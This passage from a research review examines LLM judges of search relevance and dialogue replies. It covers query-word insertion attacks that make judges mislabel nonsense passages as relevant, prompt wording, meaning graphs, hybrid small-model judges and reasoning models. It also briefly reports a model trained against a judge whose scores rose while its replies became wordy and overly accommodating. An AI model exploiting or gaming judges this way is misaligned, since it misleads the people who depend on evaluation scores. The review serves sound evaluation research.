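The clearest experiments on inserted words come from web search, where an LLM judge reads a query and a passage and labels the passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). A label of 1 means the passage is related to the query but does not answer it. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) found that passages LLMs wrongly called relevant contained more of the query's words than passages they correctly rejected. For GPT-4, the wrongly accepted passages contained 80% of the query's words on average, and the correctly rejected ones 69%.

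That is only a correlation, so they tested for a causal effect by inserting the query at a random point in a string of 100 random English words. These passages make no sense, so any label above 0 is an error caused by the query's words. With a short prompt that asked only for a number, GPT-4 labeled about 26% of them perfectly relevant. It did better with two longer prompts, and when the query's words were scattered through the passage instead of kept together. Inserting queries into real but irrelevant passages caused errors more often, but the errors were smaller, mostly a label of 1. GPT-4o mostly avoided these errors, particularly in the nonsense passages.

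The short prompt did well on the usual measure of agreement with human labels, so that measure had hidden the weakness.

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, repeated the test with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B and found little effect. They inserted the query or its keywords up to three times, in several positions, and GPT-4o never gave a label of 2 or 3 to more than 1% of passages. Llama gave those labels to no more than about 5%, except when keywords came at the end of scrambled text, where the rate was 22.3%. They did not test the GPT-4 version that had failed, so their results confirm GPT-4o's resistance but do not contradict the earlier finding.

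Tamber and Lin also tried the reverse edit, adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage. GPT-4o still gave at least 94% of these passages a score of 2 or 3. Tamber and Lin call this a serious vulnerability, and it is one for a search engine that might display spam. But the scores are mostly defensible as judgments of relevance, because the passages still contain the answer.

In 2026 Yu, Li and colleagues, in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, separated words from meaning more cleanly. They put one sentence at the start of passages that both people and the LLM had labeled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", the sentence was one of three:

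- an answer without the query's words, "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan under suitable conditions";
- the query's words without an answer, in a sentence stating that "goldfish" and "grow" appear together as an example of word grouping;
- the query itself.

Gemma 3 4B gave the sentence containing only the query's words about the same labels as the one containing the answer, and it labeled most passages containing the full query perfectly relevant. Qwen3 8B mostly gave the sentence with only the query's words a 0, and both it and Mistral 7B were fairly resistant to the full query. Even small models of similar size therefore differ greatly in how much borrowed words affect their labels.

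The models mostly gave the passages with a real answer a 1 or 2, and Yu and colleagues conclude that LLMs underrate answers that lack the query's words. But a 2 seems right for one good sentence in front of an irrelevant passage, because the scale that Alaofi and colleagues print uses that label for an answer hidden among extraneous material. Only the lower labels are errors, and obscure wording may have contributed to them, such as "orange cyprinids" for goldfish.

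These experiments show that query words by themselves can raise an LLM judge's score, which a correlation could not establish. As in the dialogue results, the weaker models were fooled and GPT-4o was not. The size of the effect can't be applied to dialogue, however, because search passages usually contain many of the query's words whether or not they are relevant, and search engines have long used such matches as evidence of relevance, whereas a good reply in conversation may share almost no words with the context. An inserted query also does not fit into the surrounding passage, while the borrowed words in an adversarial negative are part of a fluent sentence.

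The design would transfer easily to LLM judges. Changing "The movie was really good, it was worth watching it" to "The movie was really good, I enjoyed it" removes "worth" and "watching" but leaves the reply just as irrelevant to the canyon. If a judge's score fell, the borrowed words had been raising it. Rewriting a good reply such as "Yes, it's worth seeing" as "Definitely, don't miss it" would test whether judges penalize good replies that borrow no words from the context.

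### Tests from 2026

More recent work on controlled edits mostly covers LLM judges in general. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses five edits that work in many languages: cutting off the end of an answer, shuffling its sentences, changing its numbers, deleting names and padding it with repeated sentences. None of the five borrows words from a context, since the padding repeats the answer's own sentences. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) generates some edits that should reverse a judge's verdict and others, such as paraphrasing and reformatting, that should leave it unchanged. Using both kinds exposes judges that react to every change as well as those that react to none.

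*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reverses the judge's criterion and leaves the reply unchanged, using 1,000 health conversations with replies by Gemma and LLaMA models. The verdict flipped as intended for only 16.8% of the Gemma replies and 32.2% of the LLaMA replies. Some unchanged verdicts may be correct, since a reply that never mentions a treatment fails both a criterion that requires recommending it and one that requires advising against it. Still, such low figures suggest that the criterion often had little effect on the verdict. A dialogue judge with the same flaw could give an irrelevant reply a good score for relevance simply because it reads well.

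A judge's weaknesses can also emerge when a model is trained to raise its scores. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, a small Qwen model learned to write DailyDialog replies that an LLM judge scored highly. The scores rose throughout training, but the replies became wordy and overly accommodating. In a blind comparison with the human replies, people preferred the model's replies 36.5% of the time before this training and never after it. The judge had rewarded surface coherence, but it scored each reply by its similarity to the true human reply, and the experiment did not measure overlap with the context.

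## What changing the prompt does: wording, meaning graphs and a second model's score

Researchers have tried to improve LLM judges of dialogue by rewording the prompt and by adding information to it, such as a graph of the conversation's meaning or a small trained judge's score. These changes often raise a judge's correlation with human ratings, but the published results do not show that they make a judge accept fewer adversarial negatives. One way of combining an LLM with a small judge probably makes it accept more.

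### Wording alone

In *SLIDE*, Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three rating prompts on 600 context-reply pairs from each of three collections. The G-Eval prompt includes evaluation steps and restricts the answer to a score. Chiang and Lee's prompt words the question as it would be for a human rater and allows an answer in any form. Zhao and colleagues wrote the third prompt, which has a short question about each quality and no evaluation steps. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings.

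| Model | Prompt | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | G-Eval | 0.447 | 0.516 | 0.642 |
| GPT-3.5 | Plain prompt | 0.518 | 0.506 | 0.590 |
| GPT-3.5 | Chiang and Lee | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.667 |
| GPT-4 | G-Eval | 0.641 | 0.597 | 0.696 |
| GPT-4 | Plain prompt | 0.709 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| GPT-4 | Chiang and Lee | 0.723 | 0.701 | 0.678 |

On DailyDialog++, switching GPT-3.5 from the G-Eval prompt to Chiang and Lee's raised the correlation by 0.185. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the G-Eval prompt raised it by 0.194, so the wording mattered almost as much as the model. GPT-4 was less sensitive to the wording, and its correlation varied by 0.082 across the three prompts. No prompt was best in every case. On PersonaChat and TopicalChat, the plain prompt gave the highest correlation for GPT-4 and the lowest for GPT-3.5.

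The three prompts differ in several ways at once, so we can't tell from the table which difference matters. It is also unclear what the plain prompt was. *SLIDE* prints a version that asks for an engagingness score from 0 to 1 and includes a worked example. *DRE* repeats the same correlations for GPT-3.5 but prints a prompt that asks for one overall score from 0 to 5, with no example.

Chiang and Lee had already tested some of these differences separately in 2023, using ChatGPT on Topical-Chat. They kept the task description and criteria the same and changed only the evaluation steps and the form of the answer.

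| Version of the prompt | Naturalness | Coherence | Engagingness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated steps, score only (G-Eval) | 0.393 | 0.468 | 0.549 | 0.311 |
| No steps, score only | 0.408 | 0.443 | 0.557 | 0.358 |
| No steps, free answer | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.611 | 0.563 |
| No steps, score and then explanation | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.567 | 0.580 |
| No steps, analysis and then score | 0.573 | 0.486 | 0.628 | 0.725 |

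The generated steps made little difference, except that they lowered the correlation for groundedness. Chiang and Lee point out that such steps often only paraphrase the criteria. Removing the requirement to answer with only a number improved results on all four qualities, and asking for an analysis before the score gave the best result on three of them.

Asking for an explanation after the score also beat asking for the score alone. This is surprising because the model generates the score first, so the explanation cannot affect it. Chiang and Lee suspect that asking for an explanation leads the model to give ratings that are easier to justify. When they lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, G-Eval's correlations fell considerably, while those of the prompts that asked for explanations mostly stayed the same.

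This advice may not hold for every task. *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?* (2024), a study of LLM ratings of short stories, reports that asking for an explanation had a negligible effect on the ratings. Adding guidelines for the rater seemed to lower the correlation with human ratings.

None of these experiments separately measured how prompt wording affects the scoring of adversarial negatives. *SLIDE* prints scores for only one such reply, the irrelevant one about the pet. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval rejected that reply and Chiang and Lee's prompt did not, even though Chiang and Lee's prompt has the higher correlation overall. A higher correlation therefore does not guarantee that a judge will reject adversarial negatives.

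### What a meaning graph contains

Yang and colleagues add a different kind of information to the prompt: Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which represents a sentence's meaning as a graph of who does what to whom. The nodes are concepts, such as people and events, and the labeled edges are the relations between them. Sentences that express the same meaning in different words can have the same graph.

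*On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan, 2026) uses the sentence "Obama receives Netanyahu" as an example. Its graph has a node for the event of receiving, with an edge labeled ARG0 to Obama, who does the receiving, and an edge labeled ARG1 to Netanyahu. Swapping the two names would swap the edges but leave the word counts unchanged. A standard notation with nested brackets turns the graph into text, so an LLM can read it in a prompt.

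Meaning graphs are attractive for judging dialogue because they can distinguish two uses of the same word. In the conversation about sightseeing, "worth" is about seeing the canyon, while in the irrelevant reply it is about watching a movie. A judge that compared the relations around "worth" would have a reason to reject the reply.

### The small judge with a gate

Yang and colleagues use the graphs first in a small trained judge and then in the LLM's prompt. The software library amrlib parses the context and the reply into graphs, and another program simplifies them. The small judge processes the text and the graphs in two separate networks, called encoders.

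The text encoder is a standard transformer. It represents each word as a list of numbers and updates that list with a weighted average of information from the other words. These weights are called attention. The graph encoder does the same for the nodes of the graph, but also uses the relation between each pair of nodes:

h′ᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W_V h′ⱼ + W_R rᵢⱼ)

Here h′ⱼ represents node j, rᵢⱼ the relation between nodes i and j, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. W_V and W_R are matrices that the judge learns in training. The relation also affects αᵢⱼ, so how much "movie" contributes to the representation of "worth" can depend on how the graph connects them.

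A gate then combines the text representation H_S with the graph representation H_A:

g = σ(W_G H_S + b)

H = g × H_S + (1 − g) × H_A

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If a feature has the value 0.8 in the text representation and 0.2 in the graph representation, and the gate g is 0.75, the combined value is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. The gate depends only on the text, so a surprising graph does not get more weight.

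A final layer converts H into the probability that the reply is valid. Yang and colleagues train the judge on DailyDialog++ both to predict the correct label and to make the text and graph representations similar for positive responses and less similar for negative ones.

The full judge classified 86.81% of replies correctly, compared with 83.81% for a version with only the text encoder and 84.73% for one with only the graph encoder. Removing the gate lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point, and removing the objective of matching text and graph lowered it by less.

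The graphs therefore helped this judge, but other small judges have done better without them. Yang and colleagues list DEB at 82.04%, its accuracy after training on adversarial negatives alone. But DEB reached 92.65% in 2020 when Sai and colleagues trained it on both kinds of negatives. The small judge in *SLIDE* reached 91.05%.

To explain how the graphs help, Yang and colleagues show maps of the attention weights for the conversation in which Kevin answers a question about a girlfriend by asking about old school friends. They report that the text encoder strongly links "school" and "friend" in the reply with "school" and "girlfriend" in the context, while the graph encoder links them more weakly. They take this to mean that the graph encoder relies less on shared words. The evidence is thin because it comes from one conversation and a weak link does not show how the encoder produced its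 result. The text and the caption also give conflicting accounts of which map belongs to which encoder.

The maps describe the small judge, not the LLM. GPT-4 receives the graph as text, processes it like the rest of the prompt, and never runs the graph encoder.

### The prompt for the canyon and the movie

Yang and colleagues print one complete prompt, for the reply about the movie. It begins with an instruction to rate the reply, using the small judge's probability and the graph as aids. A reminder to read carefully follows, and then the question of how coherent the reply is on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt then gives the context, the reply, the graph and the line "SLM score: 0.32", where "SLM" refers to the small judge. It ends with a form for the score only.

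The small judge thus gave the reply a 32% probability of being valid. The prompt labels this number only as a "prediction probability", with no explanation of what it predicts or how often the small judge is right. GPT-4 has to infer that a low value is a warning about relevance. The same number also appears in the prompts for naturalness and engagingness, although neither definition includes relevance.

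The graph has one part for the request for a recommendation, one for the canyon and one for the reply. Its more serious flaw is that the words "worth" and "see" from the question are attached to the top of the graph instead of to the canyon. The graph therefore doesn't show that the canyon is what may be worth seeing, the relation that was supposed to separate the two uses of "worth". GPT-4 would have to work out that relation from the text.

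Yang and colleagues do not report GPT-4's rating of this reply, with or without the additions, so the example shows how the method works but not whether it helped.

### Results with and without each addition

To measure each addition's contribution, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-4 with only the small judge's score, with only the graph, and with both. The table gives the correlations on DailyDialog++ for these versions and for G-Eval.

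| GPT-4 prompt | Standard set, Pearson | Adversarial set, Pearson | Adversarial set, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval | 0.432 | 0.430 | 0.453 |
| Small judge's score only | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.552 |
| Graph only | 0.543 | 0.552 | 0.521 |
| Both | 0.569 | 0.563 | 0.583 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the graph contributes more than the small judge's score. They put the difference at 7.4%, which matches the relative drop in the Pearson correlation, from 0.563 to 0.521, when they remove the graph. Spearman's coefficient supports the opposite conclusion, because removing the graph lowers it by 5.2% and removing the small judge's score lowers it by 10.6%. The Pearson correlations with only the graph added and with only the score added differ by 0.031, which is less than the standard error of either one.

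The ranking of the two additions also differs between versions of the paper. On the adversarial set of PersonaChat, adding only the small judge's score gives a Spearman correlation of 0.6504 in an earlier version and 0.6004 in the published one. Adding only the graph gives 0.6309 in both, so the one-digit change makes the graph look better than the score in the published version. The paper's tables also contain impossible p-values, so small differences in its results deserve little trust.

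The lead over G-Eval is much larger, at 0.133 on the adversarial set, but the graph and the score may not account for all of it. Yang and colleagues did not test their own template with both removed. G-Eval's prompt is worded differently, and wording alone can change a correlation by this much.

*SLIDE* gives a rough idea of how much the prompt's wording matters, because its plain prompt closely resembles the one that Yang and colleagues use. With GPT-4, the plain prompt beat G-Eval by 0.068 on DailyDialog++, 0.140 on PersonaChat and 0.049 on TopicalChat. The full method of Yang and colleagues beat G-Eval by 0.133, 0.140 and 0.160 on the three adversarial sets. If the wording had the same effect in both studies, it would account for between a third and all of that lead. This estimate is only indicative because the two studies calculate their correlations differently, but it shows how much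 the missing run matters.

The additions do not seem to help specifically with adversarial negatives either. Averaged over the three collections, the full method scored 0.145 higher than G-Eval on the adversarial sets and 0.135 higher on the standard sets. If graphs mainly corrected errors caused by borrowed words, the lead should be much larger on the adversarial sets, where the irrelevant replies borrow words.

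### Meaning graphs in other tasks

Experiments on other tasks give little reason to expect a large benefit from the graphs. In *Analyzing the Role of Semantic Representations in the Era of Large Language Models*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) added AMR graphs to GPT-4's prompts for five tasks. Performance fell on four and rose slightly on the fifth, which was writing database queries.

The task most like judging adversarial negatives was PAWS, in which GPT-4 had to decide whether two sentences that share most of their words were paraphrases. The graphs lowered its score from 78.25 to 75.21. They corrected its answer on 16.5% of the pairs but made it wrong on 20.2%.

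An example from Jin and colleagues shows how a graph can make word overlap more misleading. "Her swan song disappointed her fans" means that her final performance disappointed them. The graph represents "swan song" literally, as a song modified by "swan", so it resembles the graph for "her bird song" more than the graph for "her final performance". A graph built from the context's words can keep the ambiguity that an adversarial negative exploits. The same could happen with the conversation in which push-ups are "a piece of cake".

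This may be because LLMs read the notation poorly. *SR-LLM* (2025) proposes rewriting each graph as ordinary sentences with fixed rules, then smoothing them with a language model. It also reports large gains from fine-tuning a model on text combined with such representations.

Nguyen and colleagues could not reproduce the gains from fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on nine of the same tasks, with and without AMR. Only 2 of 36 comparisons showed a significant difference, one in each direction, which is about what chance would produce. The earlier gains seem to come from weak baselines. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, *SR-LLM* gives a score of 35.5 for Llama trained on text alone, but Nguyen and colleagues obtained 90.9. In a further test, AMR gave the models no information about relations that they could not get from the text.

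None of this work tested judges of dialogue, and Nguyen and colleagues used much smaller models than GPT-4. Graphs could still help with conversations, where a word like "it" may refer to something several lines back. But the canyon graph does not show what "it" refers to, so the printed example doesn't support that idea.

### How *SLIDE* combines two judges

A small judge can also contribute after the LLM has given its rating. Zhao and colleagues had found that their small judge recognized positive responses better than GPT-4, while GPT-4 recognized adversarial negatives better. *SLIDE* therefore picks between their scores as follows, reading its conditions in the printed order:

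1. If the small judge's score is at least 0.5, use that score.
2. Otherwise, if the LLM's score is below 0.5, use the LLM's score.
3. Otherwise, average the two.

If the small judge gives a reply 0.7 and the LLM gives it 0.1, the final score is 0.7, and the LLM's low rating has no effect. If the small judge gives 0.3 and the LLM gives 0.9, the final score is 0.6, so a high LLM rating can raise the score of a reply that the small judge rated low.

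This rule reduces false rejection but increases false acceptance. On DailyDialog++, the small judge accepted 91.8% of the positive responses, so the combination can reject at most 8.2% of them, while GPT-4 alone rejected 19.6% in the yes/no test. But the small judge also accepted 9.7% of the adversarial negatives, so the combination must accept at least that share however good the LLM is, while GPT-4 alone accepted 2.6%.

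The printed conditions overlap, because a reply can score high with the small judge and low with the LLM. If the LLM's condition were checked first, all such replies would be rejected, including the good ones that the small judge is there to recognize. The printed order is therefore probably the intended one.

The individual scores fit this account. GPT-4 alone scored the good reply about the Dragon Boat Festival below 3 with both G-Eval's prompt and Chiang and Lee's. The combined score was 5.00, much closer to the 4.70 that people gave. The irrelevant reply about the pet got a combined score of 2.40, slightly higher than GPT-4 alone gave it with either prompt.

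On DailyDialog++, the combination raised GPT-4's correlation from 0.709 to 0.773, Gemini's from 0.660 to 0.760 and GPT-3.5's from 0.518 to 0.727. But the small judge alone had a correlation of 0.728, so adding GPT-3.5 did not improve it. Combining the judges lowered GPT-4's correlation on the other two collections, from 0.737 to 0.713 on PersonaChat and from 0.745 to 0.711 on TopicalChat.

### The two stages of *DRE*

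In *DRE*, Zhao and colleagues use the small judge both before and after the LLM gives its rating. In the first stage, the prompt contains the small judge's probability, its measure of the distance between context and reply, and the two combined. Unlike the prompt of Yang and colleagues, it also includes the accuracy of the small judge and of GPT-4 in classifying replies. The LLM returns an overall score and an "influence" score, its own estimate of how much the small judge affected the rating.

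In the second stage, the method multiplies the LLM's score by a coefficient, s_c, which is the same combination of distance and probability that *SLIDE* uses as the small judge's score:

final score = s_c × LLM's score

The coefficient s_c lies between 0 and 2 and multiplies the LLM's score. A score of 2.5 becomes 4.0 if s_c is 1.6, and 1.0 if s_c is 0.4. Zhao and colleagues explain s_c as a way to correct the LLM's low scores for good replies, but it can also lower the scores of bad ones.

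Zhao and colleagues tested each stage alone and both together. The table gives Pearson correlations on DailyDialog++ for every model except DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

| LLM | Alone | Prompt addition | Multiplier | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.448 | 0.459 | 0.723 | 0.744 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.670 | 0.617 | 0.742 | 0.753 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.615 | 0.574 | 0.717 | 0.748 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.635 | 0.685 | 0.677 | 0.699 |
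| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.648 | 0.668 | 0.657 | 0.694 |

Putting the small judge's output in the prompt lowered the correlation for Claude and Gemini, hardly changed it for GPT-3.5 and raised it for Llama and Qwen. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a GPT-3.5 judge with only the small judge's score in the prompt beat G-Eval by 0.133 on the adversarial set. In *DRE*, which includes a run without the small judge for comparison, a similar addition raised GPT-3.5's correlation by only 0.011. The small judges and prompts differ, but the contrast strengthens the suspicion that the template produced part of the lead over G-Eval.

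The multiplier helped all five models, most of all GPT-3.5. But much of the improvement may come from the small judge's own ability. *DRE* lists the small judge alone at 0.728, above GPT-3.5 with the multiplier and above Llama and Qwen with both stages. Adding Llama or Qwen to the small judge therefore apparently lowers agreement with people. Claude did best with both stages, but its 0.753 is only 0.025 higher than the small judge's score.

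Using both stages beat using the multiplier alone for every model, by 0.011 to 0.037. This is odd for Claude and Gemini, because the addition to the prompt hurts them when used by itself. The influence score may explain the gain, since it exists only when the small judge's output is in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues write that they multiply s_c by this score to get the final coefficient, but their last equation leaves it out.

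Their example about the trip to Paris suggests they did use it. The table gives the scores of the two replies, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Great Wall, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Method | Eiffel Tower reply | Great Wall reply |
|---|---|---|
| LLM alone | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Prompt addition | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Multiplier | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| Both | 4.8 | 1.2 |

The multiplier alone reduced the score of the Great Wall reply from 4.3 to 3.0, a factor of 0.70. With both stages, the score fell from 3.7 to 1.2, a factor of 0.32. If the factor came only from the small judge's s_c, it would be the same both times. Zhao and colleagues rescaled the scores for this example, so the factors are not exact, but something else also seems to have lowered the final score.

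The prompt addition lowered the LLM's score by 0.6, to 3.7, which is still high for a reply about the wrong country. Zhao and colleagues say the addition helped the LLM detect the inconsistency, but most of the correction came from a multiplication done after the LLM had scored the reply.

They also tested whether the method works on unfamiliar kinds of conversation by training the small judge only on DailyDialog++ and applying the method to the other two collections. On PersonaChat, both stages together raised Qwen's Pearson correlation from 0.559 to 0.643 but Llama's only from 0.609 to 0.614. The TopicalChat results are hard to trust because the Pearson correlations for Llama and Qwen match those obtained with the original small judge to three decimal places. Changing the small judge should have changed at least some of them.

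### Better scores for good replies or for bad ones

A higher correlation can come from raising the scores of good replies that an LLM underrated or from lowering the scores of bad ones that it overrated. *SLIDE* and *DRE* give one correlation for each collection, without separate results for positive responses and adversarial negatives, so they don't show how much each change contributed. The small judge has to change some replies' scores relative to others, because raising all of a strict judge's scores equally would leave the correlation unchanged.

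The yes/no tests suggest that the good replies matter more, at least for GPT-4, which made far more errors on them and so had more to correct. GPT-4's error rates correspond to a correlation of 0.79 with the labels, and the small judge's to 0.82. Replacing GPT-4 with the small judge would therefore raise the correlation, even though the small judge accepts adversarial negatives almost four times as often.

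In the Great Wall example, by contrast, the LLM alone scored the good reply well and the bad one far too high. The small judge corrected the LLM, which had missed a contradiction. Borrowed words didn't mislead the LLM here, since the bad reply shares no content words with the question about Paris.

The closest example of the second kind is the reply about the pet. GPT-3.5 scored it 4.00 with Chiang and Lee's prompt, and *SLIDE*, using GPT-3.5, scored it 2.79. But these two scores come from different prompts, and GPT-3.5 gave the same reply 1.25 with G-Eval, so changing the wording lowered the score more than adding the second model did.

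## Reasoning models as judges: QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and later models

A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Researchers have tested two, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, as judges of dialogue replies that include adversarial negatives. Neither clearly outperformed judges that answer directly. Both tests report only correlations with human ratings, so they don't show whether reasoning makes a judge accept fewer irrelevant replies.

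### How reasoning could help or hurt

A judge that outputs only a score must decide before it writes anything. A reasoning model can first state what the last speaker asked, then check whether the reply answers it. For the reply about the movie, it might write that the question is whether the canyon is worth seeing and that nobody has mentioned a movie. It would then have little reason to accept the reply, whatever words the reply shares with the question. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, asking ChatGPT for an analysis before the score improved its agreement with people on three of four qualities, which gives this idea some support.

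But a judge that writes at length can also invent a link between a reply and its context. The reply about fifty electrical machines in a factory does not tell anyone how to use a laundromat, but a judge could reason that it shows the speaker has some experience with machines. Long reasoning could also lead a judge to reject a good reply. "I did not hear about that" is a natural response to news of the Dragon Boat Festival, but a judge looking for faults could reject it because it ignores the date and adds nothing. This second error may matter more, because GPT-4's main error on DailyDialog++ was rejecting good replies.

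The way reasoning models are trained gives no strong reason to expect either outcome. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers usually teach reasoning with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics, and do not train the models specifically to judge.

### QwQ-32B on the adversarial sets

QwQ-32B is a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from Alibaba. Yang and colleagues prompted it directly, without meaning graphs. They also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller Alibaba model, after fine-tuning it on 12,000 dialogue examples. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings on the standard set, then on the adversarial set.

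| Judge | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval, GPT-3.5 | 0.342 / 0.329 | 0.489 / 0.455 | 0.500 / 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.369 / 0.356 | 0.479 / 0.462 | 0.493 / 0.470 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.392 / 0.378 | 0.503 / 0.478 | 0.509 / 0.489 |
| G-Eval, GPT-4 | 0.432 / 0.430 | 0.524 / 0.512 | 0.531 / 0.500 |

QwQ-32B falls between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in every column. Its lead over GPT-3.5 averages 0.028 on the adversarial sets and 0.024 on the standard sets, which is practically the same. If reasoning helped specifically with replies that reuse the context's words, the lead should be noticeably larger on the adversarial sets.

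QwQ-32B's lead may have nothing to do with reasoning. The GPT models come from another company, and in other experiments, changing only the prompt's wording has changed correlations by more than this. A better comparison would be with Qwen2.5-32B, from which Alibaba developed QwQ-32B, but Yang and colleagues did not test it. The p-values reported for QwQ-32B's correlations are also impossible, like many others in the paper's tables.

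Yang and colleagues call both Alibaba models "reasoning-focused", but Qwen2.5-7B is an ordinary model that answers without a long chain of reasoning. They fine-tuned it on dialogue text and meaning graphs, and they describe no training in reasoning. The training examples came from the same three datasets as the test replies but did not include those replies, so Qwen2.5-7B, unlike QwQ-32B, had been trained on material similar to the test.

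They also write that these models did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on all the datasets. This is true of QwQ-32B but not of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B beat GPT-3.5 with the LLM-Eval prompt on every dataset, but GPT-3.5 with the G-Eval prompt did better on both TopicalChat sets and the standard PersonaChat set.

### DeepSeek-R1-70B and Llama 3.3 70B

The comparison in *DRE* is closer to a controlled one. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B alongside a model they call DeepSeek-R1-70B, which is almost certainly a modified version of it. DeepSeek made a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 by distillation, training Llama 3.3 70B on text written by the full R1. Zhao and colleagues ran their model in roughly 40 GB on a single graphics card, which is enough for this version but not for the full R1, whose 685 billion parameters would take up about 86 GB even at one bit each. Larionov,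 Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini*, likewise treat Llama 3.3 70B as the distilled version's non-reasoning counterpart.

The two models therefore have the same size and design, and differ mainly in the extra training. That training could have changed more than how the model reasons, so the two are a close but imperfect match. The table gives each model's Pearson correlation, then its Spearman correlation, without help from the small judge.

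| Model | DailyDialog++ | PersonaChat | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.670 / 0.584 | 0.662 / 0.637 | 0.636 / 0.666 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.635 / 0.648 | 0.609 / 0.617 | 0.642 / 0.631 |

R1 has the higher Pearson correlation on two of the three collections and the higher Spearman correlation on a different pair. Averaged over the three, R1's Pearson correlation is 0.027 higher and its Spearman correlation is 0.003 lower. With 600 replies per collection, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.025, so chance could explain much of the variation.

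On DailyDialog++, different models lead on Pearson and Spearman correlation. One possible reason is that R1 separates good replies from bad ones well but orders the replies within each group poorly. Suppose people give six replies scores of 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, and a judge gives them 2, 1.5, 1, 5, 4.5 and 4. The judge separates the three bad replies from the three good ones but reverses the order within each group. Its Pearson correlation is 0.86, but its Spearman correlation is only 0.54. If R1 behaves like this, it would be better at rejecting adversarial negatives than its Spearman correlation suggests. Confirming this would require the individual scores.

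Zhao and colleagues also ran R1 with the two stages of *DRE*, the prompt addition and the multiplier, which both use their small judge. The table gives Pearson correlations.

| Collection | R1 alone | Prompt addition | Multiplier | Both | Small judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DailyDialog++ | 0.670 | 0.673 | 0.643 | 0.703 | 0.728 |
| PersonaChat | 0.662 | 0.667 | 0.646 | 0.705 | 0.711 |
| TopicalChat | 0.636 | 0.626 | 0.657 | 0.671 | 0.741 |

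On DailyDialog++, R1 was the only one of six LLMs whose correlation fell with the multiplier alone. Using both stages together raised R1's correlation on every collection, but it stayed below that of the small judge alone. Both stages also reduced R1's lead over Llama on DailyDialog++ to almost nothing, with Llama reaching 0.699. When Zhao and colleagues trained the small judge only on DailyDialog++, both stages still raised R1's correlation on PersonaChat, to 0.697.

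R1 did not consistently improve on Llama, although it took about three minutes per reply and Llama took about one. At those rates, the 1,800 replies in the evaluation would take 90 hours with R1 and 30 with Llama.

R1's correlations, like those of the other models in *DRE*, cover good and bad replies together, so they don't show which kind of error R1 made more often.

### Other tests on conversations

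No one appears to have published an experiment that switches reasoning on and off in the same model while it judges single replies in a conversation. In the closest tests, models judge whole conversations or answers to a user's follow-up questions.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When ties counted, R1 was the most accurate model on all four tests of choosing the better of two conversations, by 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points over the next-best model. It did less well at rating conversations one at a time. Its Pearson correlations with human ratings on three tests were 0.606, 0.630 and 0.669, compared with 0.615, 0.708 and 0.691 for GPT-4o. The four models differ in much more than reasoning, so these results cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

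*SLMJury* includes a more closely matched pair, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 with further training. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn exchanges with a chatbot, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first of 16 judges in agreement with larger LLM judges (Spearman correlation 0.570), and Phi-4 ranked ninth (0.215). When the standard was human ratings of summaries, Phi-4 ranked first and Phi-4-Reasoning fourth. The reasoning version may therefore have learned to judge more like other LLMs, including in their mistakes.

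None of these tests measures how judges handle irrelevant replies that reuse the context's words. QwQ-32B and the distilled R1 both date from early 2025, and no one appears to have published a test of a current leading model on such replies, with or without reasoning.

### Switching reasoning on and off in general judging

Outside dialogue, researchers have run a controlled test of how reasoning affects judges. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, so the same model can be tested both ways. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two answers to a request. They showed each pair in both orders. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, then with it; guessing would score 50%.

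| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 64.0% / 83.0% | 44.5% / 46.6% | 51.5% / 70.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% / 93.0% | 46.6% / 60.1% | 65.8% / 86.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 95.1% / 96.1% | 60.1% / 78.8% | 77.1% / 96.1% |

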